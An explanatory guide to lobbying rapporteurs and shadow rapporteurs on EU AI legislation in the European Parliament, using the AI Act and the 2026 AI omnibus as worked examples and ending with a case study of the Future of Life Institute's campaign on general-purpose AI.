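# Lobbying rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs on AI law in the European Parliament

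## Who writes the Parliament's version of a law

The European Parliament is the directly elected legislature of the European Union. Its 720 members (MEPs) share lawmaking with the Council, where national governments negotiate and vote, and both work on bills that the European Commission drafts. Most MEPs belong to a political group, a cross-border alliance of members with similar politics, such as the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D or the liberal Renew. A few MEPs do most of the Parliament's writing and bargaining on any one bill. The committee in charge appoints a rapporteur, who drafts its report on the bill and leads negotiations on it. Each of the other groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow the bill and negotiate on the group's behalf. The Parliament used this process for the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the Parliament adopted in 2024.

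Brussels lobbying trainers advise newcomers to concentrate on rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs. In *Activist Guide to the Brussels Maze 3.0*, a handbook from the digital-rights network EDRi, McNamee, Fiedler and colleagues (2019) tell campaigners to consider which MEPs should table their amendment, and call the rapporteur and shadows the "most influential". *Influencing the European Union*, written around 2011 by Bond, the British network of development charities, includes a list of people to target when a bill reaches the Parliament, with the rapporteur first and the shadow second. *How to work with the European Parliament*, a set of training slides from the Public Affairs Council, gives corporate lobbyists much the same advice. In *The European guide to citizen lobbying*, a toolkit from the NGO The Good Lobby, Alemanno (2019) advises more generally that campaigners map everyone by their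 power and their support for the change, and make policymakers the main target. Alemanno does not single out rapporteurs, but anyone who draws that map for a bill in the Parliament will find them near the powerful end because of how the procedure works.

### How a bill gets its rapporteur and shadows

The Commission writes the first draft of a law and keeps some control over the text afterwards. It can amend or withdraw its proposal until the Parliament finishes its first reading. If it rejects one of the Parliament's amendments, the Council can adopt that amendment only unanimously.

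The Parliament's president refers the bill to a lead committee, which writes the report, and asks other committees for opinions. For the AI Act this took most of a year. In November 2021 the Internal Market committee (IMCO) was provisionally the only lead, with the Italian S&D member Brando Benifei as rapporteur, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*. The Civil Liberties committee (LIBE) then became joint lead, with Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, as co-rapporteur. The two committees first met on the bill on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed it.

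Five more committees took part. Zenner's *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* lists Legal Affairs, Industry and Culture as associated committees, which have stronger rights, and Environment and Transport as committees that only gave opinions. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that Legal Affairs had exclusive competence over some topics, including transparency and human oversight. Campaigners who cared about those topics therefore had reason to look beyond the two lead committees.

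Political groups bid for the rapporteur's job on each report through what Bond calls a points system, in which bigger groups have more points to spend. According to the Public Affairs Council, the reports are shared out by the D'Hondt method. The next report goes to the group with the highest value of *s* / (*r* + 1), where *s* is the group's number of seats on the committee and *r* is the number of reports it already holds. Large groups get most of the reports this way, but small groups get some. Suppose three groups have 12, 8 and 5 seats. The group of 12 takes the first report, and its score drops to 6. The group of 8 takes the second, and its score drops to 4. The group of 12 takes the third because its 6 is still the highest score, and it then drops to 4. The fourth report goes to the group of 5.

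The winning group's coordinator, the MEP who leads its work in that committee, largely decides who becomes rapporteur. McNamee and colleagues write that an MEP who has handled the subject before is normally the automatic choice, unless that MEP seriously mismanaged an earlier file. Obholzer, Hurka and Kaeding (2019) found in *Discretion and agency loss* that coordinators also tend to pick people who think as they do, rather than MEPs who reflect the views of the group, the committee or the whole Parliament. A coordinator's opinions are therefore a fair early clue to what kind of rapporteur a bill will get.

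Shadow rapporteurs, by contrast, are mostly MEPs who put themselves forward, and coordinators choose between them when several want the same bill. *Top-down or bottom-up* (Häge and Ringe, 2020) found this using interviews and records from the 2009–2014 Parliament. A shadow is therefore often someone who was interested in the subject before any lobbyist made contact.

Steinecke (2022), in *Shadows as leaders*, describes the shadow rapporteur's job as representing the political group and acting as a check on the rapporteur. On a technical bill, the group may have no position until the shadow works one out. Colleagues leave the shadow to learn the file and then largely rely on the shadow's recommendation. To check the rapporteur, the shadow looks for concessions in each draft, objects while there is time, and warns the group against a bad deal. The two roles can conflict, because a shadow who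 has bargained with the rapporteur for a year has a stake in what they agreed.

### The AI Act line-up

*Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, lists twelve shadow rapporteurs for the AI Act. There were two lead committees, and a political group generally wanted someone in each. S&D and Renew needed only one shadow each because Benifei already covered Internal Market for S&D and Tudorache covered Civil Liberties for Renew.

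| Shadow rapporteur | Group | Lead committee |
|---|---|---|
| Deirdre Clune | EPP | Internal Market |
| Axel Voss | EPP | Civil Liberties |
| Petar Vitanov | S&D | Civil Liberties |
| Svenja Hahn | Renew | Internal Market |
| Kim van Sparrentak | Greens/EFA | Internal Market |
| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | Civil Liberties |
| Kosma Złotowski | ECR (conservative) | Internal Market |
| Kateřina Konečná | The Left | Internal Market |

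The other four were Rob Rooken (ECR), Jean-Lin Lacapelle and Jaak Madison (both of the far-right ID group), and Cornelia Ernst (The Left).

Voss, a German, was the EPP's shadow in Civil Liberties and also rapporteur for the opinion of the Legal Affairs committee, as the title page of the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) shows. He was never rapporteur for the Act as a whole. Committee minutes from the European Parliament (2022) list the other opinion rapporteurs: Eva Maydell (EPP) for Industry, Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) for Culture, Susana Solís Pérez (Renew) for Environment and Josianne Cutajar (S&D) for Transport. These four, the co-rapporteurs and the twelve shadows make eighteen people in a Parliament that then had 705 members. The five opinion committees had shadows of their own, so the full number was somewhat higher.

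### From draft report to final deal

The rapporteur writes the draft report, which is a set of proposed amendments to the Commission's text. Nobody outside the rapporteur's office has to approve it, but co-rapporteurs can block each other. The two co-rapporteurs for the AI omnibus, the bill that revised the AI Act in 2026, included only the changes they could both agree on in their draft, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Benifei and Tudorache's draft for the original Act, the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), is dated 20 April 2022 and is 161 pages long.

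Any MEP can then table amendments, even one who is not on the committee. Tabling an amendment is easy, but it matters only if the idea survives into a compromise amendment, a text that the rapporteur and shadows negotiate behind closed doors to replace many competing ones. McNamee and colleagues call this the most undemocratic stage of the process, partly because it is secret and partly because a large, well-funded lobby can persuade many MEPs to table the same wording, which creates a false impression of consensus. They add that by the time a compromise exists, it is too late to change it.

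These talks lasted months for the AI Act. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* described three meetings scheduled between 22 March and 19 April 2023. At the 29 March meeting, the groups decided that every user of a "high-risk" AI system would have to carry out an impact assessment. They also agreed on a definition of AI, taken from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agence Europe's *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* reported that the groups reached a common position on 27 April.

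The rapporteur needs a majority, so no single shadow has a veto at this point. A shadow's power to block depends on how many votes the group brings and whether the rapporteur can replace them. The negotiators can also leave a disputed question out of the package. The EPP opposed a ban on biometric identification (recognising people by their faces or other bodily traits), and Agence Europe reported that this question would go to a separate vote.

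The committee then votes by simple majority. On each article, it starts with the amendment furthest from the Commission's wording. Once an amendment passes, the committee drops conflicting ones without a vote. The joint report on the AI Act passed by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023).

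The text then goes to the plenary, where every MEP has a vote. An individual MEP can no longer table an amendment alone, and the rapporteur and shadows work to hold their groups to the committee's deal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that the plenary backed the text in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That is 80 per cent in favour, compared with 82 per cent in committee. Committees roughly mirror the sizes of the groups, so one would expect similar shares if most MEPs vote as their group's negotiators recommend.

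The June vote also started the trilogue, the closed talks in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a final text. The rapporteurs and shadows negotiate the wording for the Parliament, but the Council can refuse anything they ask for. Talks on the AI Act ran from June to December 2023 and ended in a provisional agreement on 9 December, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

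The plenary still has to approve the result and can, in theory, reject it. But most MEPs trust their negotiators to have got the best terms available, and McNamee and colleagues consider building a majority against such a deal "exceptionally difficult, but not impossible". Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

A bill that fails at first reading can go to a second reading and then to a conciliation committee. According to McNamee and colleagues, 85 per cent of bills in 2009–2014 ended at first reading, and the Parliament pushed 2 per cent through the full procedure. An advocate who loses at the compromise stage will usually have no later chance to recover.

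### The staff around them

Much of the work described so far passes through people whom nobody elected. It helps to know whom each of them works for.

- **The committee secretariat** consists of the Parliament's own civil servants, who serve the whole committee and must stay politically neutral. One official follows each report and supports the rapporteur closely. The Public Affairs Council credits some of these officials with a strong influence over a bill's content.
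- **Group advisers** work for a political group and cover one committee. They are openly political, take part in the negotiations and see internal papers such as voting lists.
- **Parliamentary assistants** work for one MEP. Some mainly keep the diary. Others run the file: Bond notes that the rapporteur's assistant usually coordinates the drafting of the report, and McNamee and colleagues say that assistants often matter as much as their MEP on some bills.

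Kai Zenner, whose list of committees appears above, has been Voss's head of office and digital policy adviser since 2017 and counts the AI Act among his main files.

### Why rapporteurs need outsiders

The advice to target rapporteurs is based on their power over the text, but lobbying them is worthwhile only because they also need something that outsiders have.

The co-rapporteurs' committees first met jointly on 25 January 2022, and the 161-page draft came out twelve weeks later. Benifei had already held the file for some months, but the schedule was still tight for a bill that ranged from recruitment software to policing. A national minister can ask a department full of lawyers whether a clause contradicts data protection law, but a rapporteur has no department and, like other MEPs, only one or a few assistants.

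Zenner counted 116 EU laws for the digital sector in November 2023, of which 77 were in force, 29 were under negotiation and 10 were planned. He recalls that from the summer of 2021, growing numbers of researchers, legal experts and AI developers told Voss's office that the AI Act would contradict or overlap with other laws, such as the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Digital Services Act and rules for medical devices. The office was learning about defects in the bill from people who had no official part in the procedure. New subjects could also come up midway through the procedure, as general-purpose AI did.

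This need explains why offices that could easily turn lobbyists away often listen to them. Bond reports that MEPs accept suggested wording from sources they trust, including charities, and that assistants sometimes seek input on a particular report. Trust matters because a rapporteur who brings a bad figure or an unworkable clause to a meeting with the shadow rapporteurs loses standing with the people whose votes the report needs. McNamee and colleagues similarly argue that policymakers in general have little time and must be credible to their colleagues, so they listen more to people who have proved reliable before.

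Lobbyists with more resources can make better use of this opening. A company with a legal department can supply finished amendments, supporting data and a lawyer to explain them, week after week. A small campaign group may know one clause better than anyone else in Brussels but still struggle to have someone there on the day negotiators discuss it.

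## How to find, time and make the approach

A small group can make up for some of that disadvantage by knowing whom to see and when. The AI omnibus is a useful example because it went through the whole procedure in about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

### Find the people

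Each bill has a page, identified by its procedure number, in the Legislative Observatory, the Parliament's public database of its lawmaking. An advocate would start with the page for the omnibus, 2025/0359(COD), to find the committees and MEPs in charge. The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the lead again, according to their joint report (European Parliament, 2026). They appointed Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, as rapporteurs on 21 January 2026. Stieffatre listed twelve shadow rapporteurs in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. The group sizes in this table are for 3 December 2026 and come from Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*.

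| Group | Seats | Internal Market | Civil Liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 185 | Arba Kokalari (co-rapporteur) | Axel Voss |
| S&D | 135 | Brando Benifei | Kristian Vigenin |
| PfE | 86 | Virginie Joron | Jaroslav Bžoch |
| ECR | 84 | Piotr Müller | none named |
| Renew | 78 | Svenja Hahn | Michael McNamara (co-rapporteur) |
| Greens/EFA | 53 | Kim van Sparrentak | Markéta Gregorová |
| The Left | 45 | Leïla Chaibi | Pernando Barrena Arza |
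| ESN | 27 | none named | Mary Khan |

PfE (Patriots for Europe) and ESN (Europe of Sovereign Nations) are far-right groups that formed after the 2024 election. Another 27 MEPs belong to no group. Voss, Benifei, van Sparrentak and Hahn had all negotiated the original AI Act, so a campaigner who met them during those negotiations already knew a third of the shadows.

The common mistake at this step is to reuse an old contact list. The Industry committee, for example, gave an opinion on the original Act but decided on 28 January 2026 not to give one on the omnibus. The Culture and Legal Affairs committees did give opinions on the omnibus, and Transport sent a letter. The sign of the mistake is an MEP who agrees warmly but cannot say when the negotiators next meet. Lists will go out of date again in January 2027, when the Parliament reassigns its offices, including committee leadership, according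 to EUmatrix's *European Parliament*.

### Count the votes

If all 720 MEPs vote, a majority is 361.

| Groups voting together | Seats | Compared with 361 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D, Renew, Greens/EFA | 451 | +90 |
| EPP, S&D, Renew | 398 | +37 |
| EPP, S&D, Greens/EFA | 373 | +12 |
| EPP, S&D | 320 | −41 |
| EPP, ECR, PfE, ESN | 382 | +21 |
| EPP, ECR, PfE | 355 | −6 |
| EPP, Renew, ECR | 347 | −14 |
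| S&D, Renew, Greens/EFA, The Left | 311 | −50 |

Every realistic majority includes the EPP, so its negotiators matter most. S&D's come next, because the centrist groups fall well short of a majority without S&D. Renew is easier to replace because the Greens can take its place. The EPP can also form a majority without S&D, Renew or the Greens by joining with the groups to its right. With only ECR and PfE, it is six votes short of a majority of all MEPs, but first reading requires only a majority of votes cast, so a few absences among opponents could be enough.

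*The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study of 5,282 roll-call votes between July 2024 and June 2026 by the Swedish research institute Sieps, found that the EPP still worked mainly with S&D, Renew and often the Greens. But the possibility of a majority with parties to its right gave the EPP more bargaining power, especially on the environment, migration and business rules. S&D and Renew have since broken off coalition talks with the EPP, on 25 November 2026, after it again sided with the far right, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026).

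Advocates can make the mistake of counting friendly groups instead of seats. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left are half of the Parliament's groups, but even with the support of all four, a proposal is still 50 votes short of a majority. Advocates should therefore be concerned if their supporters include no EPP members.

Group totals are also only an estimate, because national delegations sometimes vote differently from their group. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French members of Renew and S&D largely abstained in the final vote on the omnibus. Of the 73 French MEPs who took part, 7 voted for it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

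### Choose the moment

The co-rapporteurs had eight weeks between their appointment and the committee vote on 18 March. An advocate could change less at each stage.

Before the draft report, a lobbyist only needs to persuade the rapporteur, or both rapporteurs on a joint bill. It helps to find out what they already want. Duball's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* reports that when McNamara announced his appointment, he raised the idea of banning AI tools that make intimate deepfakes. Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, had recently caused a scandal by producing such images. A group working on this kind of abuse could bring McNamara proposed wording without having to argue that the problem deserved attention.

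The draft also changed the timetable. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, with 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the latest dates. The co-rapporteurs made those dates fixed. In *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus*, European Outdoor Group welcomed this as in line with a position that FESI, the sporting goods federation, had shared with the rapporteurs. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, the technology trade association CCIA Europe had asked for the same dates. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the dates were already in the Commission's text and the co-rapporteurs had their own reason for fixing them, legal certainty.

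Before the amendment deadline, almost any clause is open to change. Benifei could still propose a point that Kokalari had kept out of the joint draft, and Voss could propose one that McNamara had kept out. Many MEPs proposed amendments, and the numbering in the European Parliament's *Amendments* reaches at least 450. The Commission had proposed to end the registration of AI systems whose providers had judged them not to be high-risk. In February, civil society groups asked lawmakers to keep it. The committees kept the registration form and cut only two items from it. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the Commission's change, so the civil society groups cannot claim all the credit.

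During compromise talks, an advocate can still hope to change a date, an exception or a word. *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* (Stieffatre) described a compromise text of 11 March that no longer required "strict" necessity before companies could use sensitive personal data to detect bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. But a recital the committees adopted a week later contains the words "strictly necessary".

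The same compromise text gave laws on particular products precedence over the AI Act. Several business organisations wrote to the Parliament and the Council on 12 March to ask for much the same thing. Their letter came too late to get the idea into the Parliament's text, but it may have helped keep it there. The Council was due to adopt its own position on 13 March.

Once the plenary has voted, the Parliament's negotiators have a mandate and mostly bargain over the differences between their text and the Council's. The plenary backed the AI omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the first trilogue took place on 26 March. At this stage, an advocate can try to influence which points the Parliament defends and which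 it gives up, but should spend at least as much effort on national governments.

It is a mistake to wait for the final plenary vote because it is public and has a date. By then the negotiators have already struck a deal, and a lobbyist would be asking MEPs to amend it. Even political groups fail to change a deal at that stage. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that in June 2026 PfE moved to reject the omnibus deal and lost by 468 votes to 135, and that ECR's amendments never came to a vote because a majority supported the agreed text.

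### Start with the staff

A parliamentary assistant told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, that assistants and advisers do the drafting. The group was investigating lobbying on the AI Act (Schyns, 2023, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*). MEPs can also delegate technical negotiations. Laura Caroli was both Benifei's policy adviser and his lead technical negotiator on the original AI Act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

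An advocate should ask early who in the office is handling the bill and send the proposed wording to that person. It is also worth meeting the group adviser separately to find out whether the rest of the group would accept the change.

A former trainee with one of the political groups thought that advisers have very little influence on questions where there is a party line, but more on practical or unglamorous ones, because MEPs lack the time to learn the detail. The trainee also noticed that advisers never spoke when several of the group's MEPs met to discuss a bill. This is one person's impression from a few months' work, but it fits the omnibus, where a good assistant could influence the test for using sensitive data, while the exemption of industrial products from the Act was a matter for party leaders.

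Newcomers tend to hold out for a meeting with the MEP and treat the assistant, who is working on the draft, as a scheduler. They get the meeting but leave without the assistant's email address.

### Bring wording they can use

The Parliament sets out amendments in two columns, with the Commission's text on the left and the new version on the right, and marks the changed words in bold italics. An advocate who uses this format saves the assistant an hour's work and shows exactly how much the request would change the text. The bill and article in the example below are invented.

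**Article 14 – paragraph 2**

| Text proposed by the Commission | Amendment |
|---|---|
| 2. Providers shall report serious incidents to the AI Office ***without undue delay***. | 2. Providers shall report serious incidents to the AI Office ***within 72 hours of learning of them***. |

*Justification: "Without undue delay" lets each provider choose its own deadline. A limit of 72 hours gives all providers the same rule. Companies already know this limit from the GDPR, which applies it to reports of data breaches.*

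The amendment changes one phrase, and its justification gives a precedent in EU law that the MEP can cite to a sceptical shadow rapporteur. The advocate should also prepare a fallback, such as a 15-day limit, because the negotiators may need a middle position at short notice.

A real amendment can be as small as a change of date. The Commission's omnibus proposal gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output as AI-generated. The trade association CCIA Europe wanted another six months. The committees instead chose an earlier deadline of 2 November 2026, and the final law set it at 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

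A position paper is not ready to bring to a meeting if it calls for "strong safeguards" without proposing the legal wording, or if the MEP's assistant would have to ask which article it concerns.

### Keep the meeting on the record

Until 2023, only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Parliament tightened its rules that September, after the "Qatargate" bribery scandal. All MEPs must now publish scheduled meetings about parliamentary business with lobbyists or with officials of non-EU governments. This includes meetings their assistants take on their behalf. Charities and campaign groups count as lobbyists for this purpose.

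Rapporteurs must also list the outside organisations whose input they used. Kokalari and McNamara's list has 27 entries, including Google, Microsoft, the French AI company Mistral, EDRi and Save the Children. Nobody seems to have checked it closely, since two trade associations appear twice and a Norwegian minister is listed among the lobbyists, although the form has a separate section for foreign authorities.

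Compliance with the rule on meetings is also uneven. Transparency International found in 2025 that MEPs had declared more than 30,000 meetings, but that 88 MEPs, about one in eight, had declared none. Some of them may have met no lobbyists, so an empty page doesn't reliably show whether an MEP has broken the rule.

Advocates share responsibility for disclosure with the MEP. They should join the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of lobbying organisations, before they ask for a meeting, because the MEP's office will ask for a registration number. After the meeting, they should check that it appears on the MEP's page. They should also write every document on the assumption that opponents will read it.

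### How the omnibus was settled

By April the main dispute was over industrial AI. The AI Act covered AI safety components in twelve kinds of regulated product, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The Parliament wanted to leave all twelve to their own product laws, but most governments disagreed. Talks broke down in late April after twelve hours. The day before, the Social Democrats in the German parliament had written to urge their MEPs to resist any weakening of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* from the Future of Life Institute. Their coalition partner, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, was pushing for the opposite.

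In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), van Sparrentak, a political opponent of the EPP, called the breakdown a "German EPP coup together with the far right". *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) gives a fuller account, though Caroli had worked for an S&D member. She writes that Merz personally lobbied other governments and the Commission, and that France and Italy came to support the German position. The left, a minority in this Parliament, had focused on the deepfake ban and relied on governments to block the industrial exemption, a plan that nearly failed.

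The negotiators reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. Only machinery was moved out of the Act's main framework, and the Commission must write AI requirements for it under the machinery rules. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It bans "nudifier" tools and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. High-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as the co-rapporteurs' draft proposed. The Council had wanted the same dates, so they were easier to keep than most of the Parliament's other requests.

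The plenary approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The EPP, S&D and Renew cast 338 of the votes in favour. ECR, PfE and ESN cast 33, and most of their members abstained. The EPP had used the prospect of a right-wing majority to press for the industrial exemption, but it passed the law with S&D and Renew.

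## The Future of Life Institute's campaign on general-purpose AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied on the original AI Act in much the way the guides recommend, and it published most of what it asked for, so readers can compare its demands with the successive drafts of the law. MIT professor Max Tegmark founded the nonprofit in 2014. It works on existential risks, meaning events that could destroy humanity or ruin its future. In Brussels it focused mainly on general-purpose AI (GPAI), which can perform many different tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind.

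The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. It classified AI systems by use, so software for screening job applicants was "high-risk" and had to meet a long list of requirements, while a spam filter did not. A language model that could do both jobs did not fit this classification. In practice, a company that built a recruitment tool on top of the model would have to meet the requirements, even if only the model's developer could fix a fault in the model.

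### A two-person office

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined FLI in May 2021 to run its European work. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, was his only colleague on the European team until 2022, and the team had three members by that November. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said they worked mainly with the EU institutions on the AI Act. They had also approached the governments of Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and a few other countries. France then held the Council's rotating presidency, which drafts the Council's compromises, and Czechia and Sweden were next.

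The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021 in response to the Commission's public consultation. In it, Brakel (2021) predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", then OpenAI's leading language model. He wanted developers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. In the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, Eryk (2021) gave the example of an AI that the proposal would regulate when it graded students but not when it recommended biased teaching materials. FLI also wanted a much wider ban on manipulative AI.

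That same month FLI launched a website about the Act, with a newsletter that now has more than 40,000 subscribers, according to *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021). Many of the people FLI wanted to persuade probably first came across its name there while looking for the latest draft.

FLI also looked for allies. It backed a joint statement by EDRi that dealt largely with bias and discrimination. In June 2022, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022) made the case for GPAI rules. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. These partnerships let FLI, known for worrying about extinction, speak alongside groups that MEPs associated with civil rights.

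### The Council writes first

The first GPAI article came from the Council and was an exemption, nearly the opposite of what FLI had asked for four months earlier. Slovenia, which then held the presidency, drafted it after collecting written comments from 18 governments. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key passage, under which selling a GPAI system would not by itself trigger any duty in the Act. Whoever put the system to a high-risk use would count as its provider and have to meet the obligations.

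The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with proposed legal wording in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*, published in March 2022. The paper copied Slovenia's list of what GPAI can do (image recognition, translation and so on) almost word for word and attached duties to it. Developers would have to make their systems accurate, robust and secure, meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible, and assess foreseeable misuse. A notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to inspect products, would check each system before it went on sale.

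In the document, FLI also responds to proposals that particular MEPs had already made. It credits Voss's draft opinion for the Legal Affairs committee with an earlier version of the GPAI recommendation. It welcomes his proposal to limit the manipulation ban to "significant" harm but objects to another of his changes, which would have required intent. An assistant in Voss's office could have used the document page by page. It is unclear whether Voss had originally taken the GPAI idea from FLI, since FLI's consultation response was public before he wrote his draft.

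France then replaced the Slovenian exemption with duties. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, set requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency and accuracy for providers of GPAI that might end up in high-risk uses. The new articles were numbered 4a to 4c, as FLI's had been in March, and FLI had been in touch with the French government. The shared numbering is weak evidence of FLI's influence, however, because the number may have been circulating already. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) noted the same month that France was considering a move to Article 4a after comments from other governments.

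France's text also differed in content by letting providers assess themselves and exempting small and medium-sized companies. Its Article 4c exempted any provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. FLI spent the next year and a half attacking this opt-out.

Industry thought France had gone too far, and in September 2022 ten European software associations asked the EU to leave GPAI out of the Act, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022). A month later, FLI and nine other organisations, including EDRi and Access Now, wrote to MEPs. In *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), they asked that GPAI developers meet every requirement for high-risk systems, because a few rich companies built the models and could fix faults that their customers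 could not see.

The position the Council adopted in December kept duties for GPAI providers, but it also kept self-assessment and the opt-out, and left much of the detail to later implementing acts.

### Signs of access

Politico profiled FLI in November 2022. According to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise, but found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". The article reported that Google and Microsoft had lost some arguments to FLI, and that the co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache was pushing for a broader ban on manipulative AI. FLI had wanted one since 2021, because the Commission's ban covered only "subliminal" techniques.

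Zenner's remark is good evidence that FLI had reached the right person, since he clearly knew its arguments well enough to judge them. Tudorache's position is weaker evidence. He agreed with FLI, but other groups also thought the manipulation ban too narrow, and the article doesn't show where he got the idea.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Parliament had not yet settled its position, so its negotiators had to decide how to handle a technology their constituents were now using. According to IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act*, Tudorache and Benifei proposed early in 2023 to treat AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing as high-risk. That would have covered a lot of harmless text. The Parliament eventually put duties on the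 developers of the underlying models instead.

In March 2023, FLI published its best-known document, an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Elon Musk signed it. Twelve MEPs replied in April with their own letter, which they presented as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023). Both co-rapporteurs and eight of the twelve shadow rapporteurs, including Voss, signed the reply. The other four shadow rapporteurs belonged to The Left and the far-right ID group. The MEPs rejected some of FLI's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its main point, that powerful AI needed political attention, and promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". A foundation model is a model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the term overlaps heavily with GPAI.

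The MEPs' reply connects FLI more directly than any other document to the people who wrote the Parliament's text. But it doesn't show that FLI's lobbying of their offices had worked, because the MEPs were answering a public letter signed by famous people and had already been negotiating over GPAI for months. According to China Daily (2023), Tegmark told reporters that a key aim of the pause letter had been to bring discussion of regulation into the mainstream. The letter achieved this within four weeks.

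Others also pressed for the same rules. In April, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere published a brief, with more than 50 signatories, against exempting GPAI (AI Now Institute, *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*).

The Parliament responded with Article 28b, which the plenary adopted in June 2023. It required developers of foundation models to identify risks, test their models and document them. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* reported fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Tudorache said the negotiators had modelled the penalties on the EU's other recent digital laws.

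### The last six months

*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) sets out FLI's demands for the trilogue in July. FLI supported most of Article 28b but wanted it to cover all general-purpose AI. It preferred the Council's single category to the Parliament's separate category of foundation models, which it feared could reward a developer for selling its model only as a finished product and refusing to let smaller companies build on it.

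They also proposed a new clause on "know your customer" checks, which banks use against money laundering. A developer would ask its business customers what they planned to do with a model, check from time to time that they were doing it, and cut off access if they created a danger. The other demands were external inspection before release, an end to the Article 4c opt-out, and an independent EU agency for AI.

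Around fifteen industry associations wanted to keep the opt-out. Before the early October trilogue, they asked negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses and limit their liability for what others did, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*.

Governments posed the more serious threat. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models that autumn. France had drafted the first duties for GPAI providers eighteen months before, but by now it had a model developer of its own, Mistral. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) lists Spain among the countries that challenged the Parliament's approach. Spain's position was more complicated, because it held the presidency and had circulated draft duties for the most powerful models in early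 November.

In a final 36-hour round of talks in December, the negotiators agreed to split GPAI models into tiers. According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), a model would automatically count as posing "systemic" risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the new AI Office could add other models, for example because many businesses used them.

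### What FLI asked for and what it got

The table compares FLI's July 2023 demands with the Act as adopted.

| FLI's demand | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One category that includes foundation models and generative AI | Refers only to general-purpose AI | Met |
| No opt-out for developers that rule out high-risk uses | Duties on GPAI models apply whatever uses the developer rules out | Met |
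| Duties in the law itself, without waiting for implementing acts | Duties are in the law, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail | Mostly met |
| The same duties for all GPAI | Basic duties for most models, fewer for open-source ones, more for those with systemic risk | Partly met |
| An independent EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission | Partly met |
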